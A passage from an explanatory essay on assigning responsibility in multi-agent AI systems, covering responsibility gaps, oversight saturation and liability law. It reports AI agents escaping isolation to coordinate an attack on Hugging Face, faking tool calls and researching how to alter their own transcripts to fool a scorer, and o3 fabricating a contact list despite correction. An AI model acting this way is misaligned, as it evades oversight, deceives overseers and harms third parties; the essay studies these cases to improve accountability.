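Shi suggests that a gap often means that managers did not assign tasks in an accountable way, and that a second-order gap often means that the leadership gave managers no way to do so. The database crash fits this pattern. The supervisor could have prevented it by limiting each worker to 333 requests a minute, so adding the supervisor to the model closes the gap. If nobody had told the supervisor what the database could handle, the company should ask whose job that was.

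### Acting in order

Making agents act one after another can close a gap, but it can also create diffusion. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a salsa competition in which every team must present a woman and a man in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each have a red, a white and a blue costume. They choose without consulting each other, turn up in three different colours, and the organisers disqualify them. If they instead choose in turn and see the earlier choices, the result depends on the order:

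| Order | Who could guarantee a match | Result if the team fails |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody | Gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | One responsible person |

Having agents act in turn does not always help. If the three workers set their request rates in turn and the first two choose 600, they overload the database before the third can act. Taking turns also cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once, because an agent that can prevent an outcome without seeing the others' moves can still prevent it when it sees them.

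Avoiding both gaps and diffusion is especially restrictive. Once an agent in the sequence can guarantee a good result, it is responsible for any bad one. Later agents will share that responsibility unless its move settles the result. A team with neither problem therefore cannot have a second agent that catches failures the first could have prevented.

A company is usually better off keeping the second check, even though it spreads responsibility, because the ledger already gives the tester and the reviewer separate duties.

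Checking a large design for gaps and diffusion is hard. If each agent chooses between two actions, thirty agents have about a billion possible combinations. Jiang and Naumov prove that, for designs written as compact logical formulas, checking for gaps belongs to a harder class of problems (Π₃-complete) than checking for diffusion (Π₂-complete). Checking that a design has neither is only as hard as checking for diffusion. With a few agents and simple choices, a company can still list every case.

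### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' conduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

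The investigators could attribute some conduct to individual agents. They identified the agent that set up the main message board and another that coordinated much of the work. They estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment from the coordinator, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

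Neither of these two agents was clearly indispensable. A different message board had existed for about five hours before the main one, and roughly 90% of assignments came from agents other than the coordinator. If no single agent could have prevented the attack, Naumov and Tao's test would leave a responsibility gap among the agents. But each of the 700 could presumably have declined to take part, so a less demanding test would diffuse responsibility across all of them.

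The evidence supports the overall picture better than it supports claims about particular agents. The data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the agents had faked tool calls in some transcripts, though on a small scale. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The company that answers for the agents is much easier to identify. They all ran on OpenAI's behalf, and keeping them apart was OpenAI's job. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If so, they could connect the conduct of hundreds of agents to decisions people made.

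### From an agent to a person

In other cases, investigators find the agent at fault but cannot trace it to an accountable principal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, call this principal attribution failure. It can happen in three ways:

- **Shared credentials:** the agent uses an account that several principals share, or that has no link to any of them.
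- **Multi-user agents:** the agent works for several people, and the log does not record whose task it was doing.
- **Missing links:** the company's identity system does not connect the agent to an accountable principal.

Suppose the tester works for five product teams and its log entries name only the tester. The company can tell that the tester skipped a run, but not which team asked for the run or should have noticed that it was missing. Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent's identifier to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. For a shared tester, the log should also name the person who requested each task.

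An owner also matters when a supervisor shuts down but the agents it started keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass to every agent below the supervisor, and that each agent have a time limit in case the signal fails.

The database crash is an example of what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, where harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and no single action is decisive. Better records would not have identified a responsible agent, because the harm can be attributed only to the whole set of agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies assign accountability in advance, for example to the owner of a system or to whoever approves its use. The company could make one engineer answerable for the total load on the database, whichever agents produce it. That engineer would also need the power to limit the load, or they would be blamed for crashes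 they could not prevent.

### Reviewers with too much to review

A named person cannot oversee agents that work faster than anyone can check. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and describe how it weakens human review. Reviewers come to trust automated results too much, and repeated approval requests tire them until they approve by reflex. Over time, they may lose the skills they need to judge the work.

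Suppose a careful review takes five minutes, so one person can do 96 in an eight-hour day. If the agents submit 480 patches a day, the reviewer has one minute for each. The log will show 480 human approvals, but very few of those patches will have been reviewed carefully. The reviewer could not have met the duty, which is an excuse under the conditions for dereliction. The company should hold whoever set the workload accountable.

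Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Software can approve low-risk, easily reversed actions, which leaves people more time for the rest. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent and undo its work, because a person who can only approve actions has no way to prevent a failure.

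A company can measure how often reviewers miss faulty patches by planting some among the real ones. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted patches when they have plenty of time but only 40% on a normal day, the workload is probably the cause, and replacing the reviewers would not help. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they stay engaged and keep their skills.

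### What the law asks of companies

The law has long held employers generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The comparison with AI agents is useful because in both cases a principal delegates work that it cannot fully observe. But an AI agent, unlike an employee, is not a legal person, so a harmed customer cannot sue it. If a court cannot find a responsible person or company behind the agent, the customer gets no compensation.

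Deciding which people should answer is harder when several companies build, supply or use one agent. Suppose the tester belongs to an outside supplier, which built it on another company's model. The software company dealt with the customers, the supplier holds the tester's logs, and the model's developer knows how it trained the model. Each has part of the evidence and can argue that the main cause lay with one of the others.

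Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. The less of a system a company governs itself, the more it depends on controls that others operate, so it should settle by contract, before the work starts, who keeps the logs, who may inspect them and who pays for which failures.

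California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm alleged in a lawsuit. The law does not make them automatically liable. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that another person or company was at fault. The three companies behind the tester could therefore still blame one another, but they could not defend themselves by arguing that the tester acted autonomously.

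The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used for recruitment or credit scoring. A team that fixes bugs in ordinary business software would usually fall outside this class. For high-risk systems, three sets of duties bear most directly on accountability:

- **Logging (Article 12):** the system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
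- **Human oversight (Article 14):** the design must let people understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, override its output and stop it.
- **Deployers (Article 26):** a company that uses the system must follow the instructions for use and monitor its operation. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

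In 2026, the EU postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products subject to certain EU safety laws.

The oversight duties address some of the same weaknesses as Reid and colleagues' recommendations, since a reviewer without the time or authority to intervene would hardly satisfy those duties. The logging duty covers only events, so a company still needs a ledger to detect neglect.

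### Can an agent itself be accountable?

Cranefield and Oren view accountability as a process of informing, debating and judging that an agent can take part in whether or not it has a conscience.

Others hold people responsible. Braham and van Hees's agency condition requires the ability to tell right from wrong, and philosophers dispute whether any AI system has that ability. Jiang and Naumov think that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. Shi compares designers to the guardians of young children, who may have to answer for a child's crime.

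A company can run a supervised team without settling this dispute. It can require the tester to explain its actions and still make a person answer to the customers. The dispute matters more when a company wants the agent's accountability to replace a person's, which would leave customers with nobody to compensate them.

Sanctions on agents can still be useful. If the supervisor gives the tester's job to another agent or removes the tester's permission to report results, the tester can do less damage, whether or not the sanction deters it. Alqithami's simulations also suggest that restricting an agent is more dependable than punishing it, although the simulated agents were not language models.

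Reid and colleagues describe a real sanction in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The Village eventually banned o3 after months of fabrications. The ban was a remedy, but it came after the damage and applied only on that platform.

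A lost reputation works differently, because it changes which agent others choose for the next job. This requires a permanent identifier, since otherwise the supplier could erase the tester's bad record by restarting it under a new name.

Penalties can also give agents a reason to hide their conduct. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face case researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had completed their tasks. Sanctions are therefore another reason to keep logs out of the agents' reach.

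Sanctions probably change behaviour most when they affect the people behind an agent. If a testing agent skips runs, removing one copy of it doesn't change the others. A supplier that loses a contract over the skipped runs has a reason to fix every copy.
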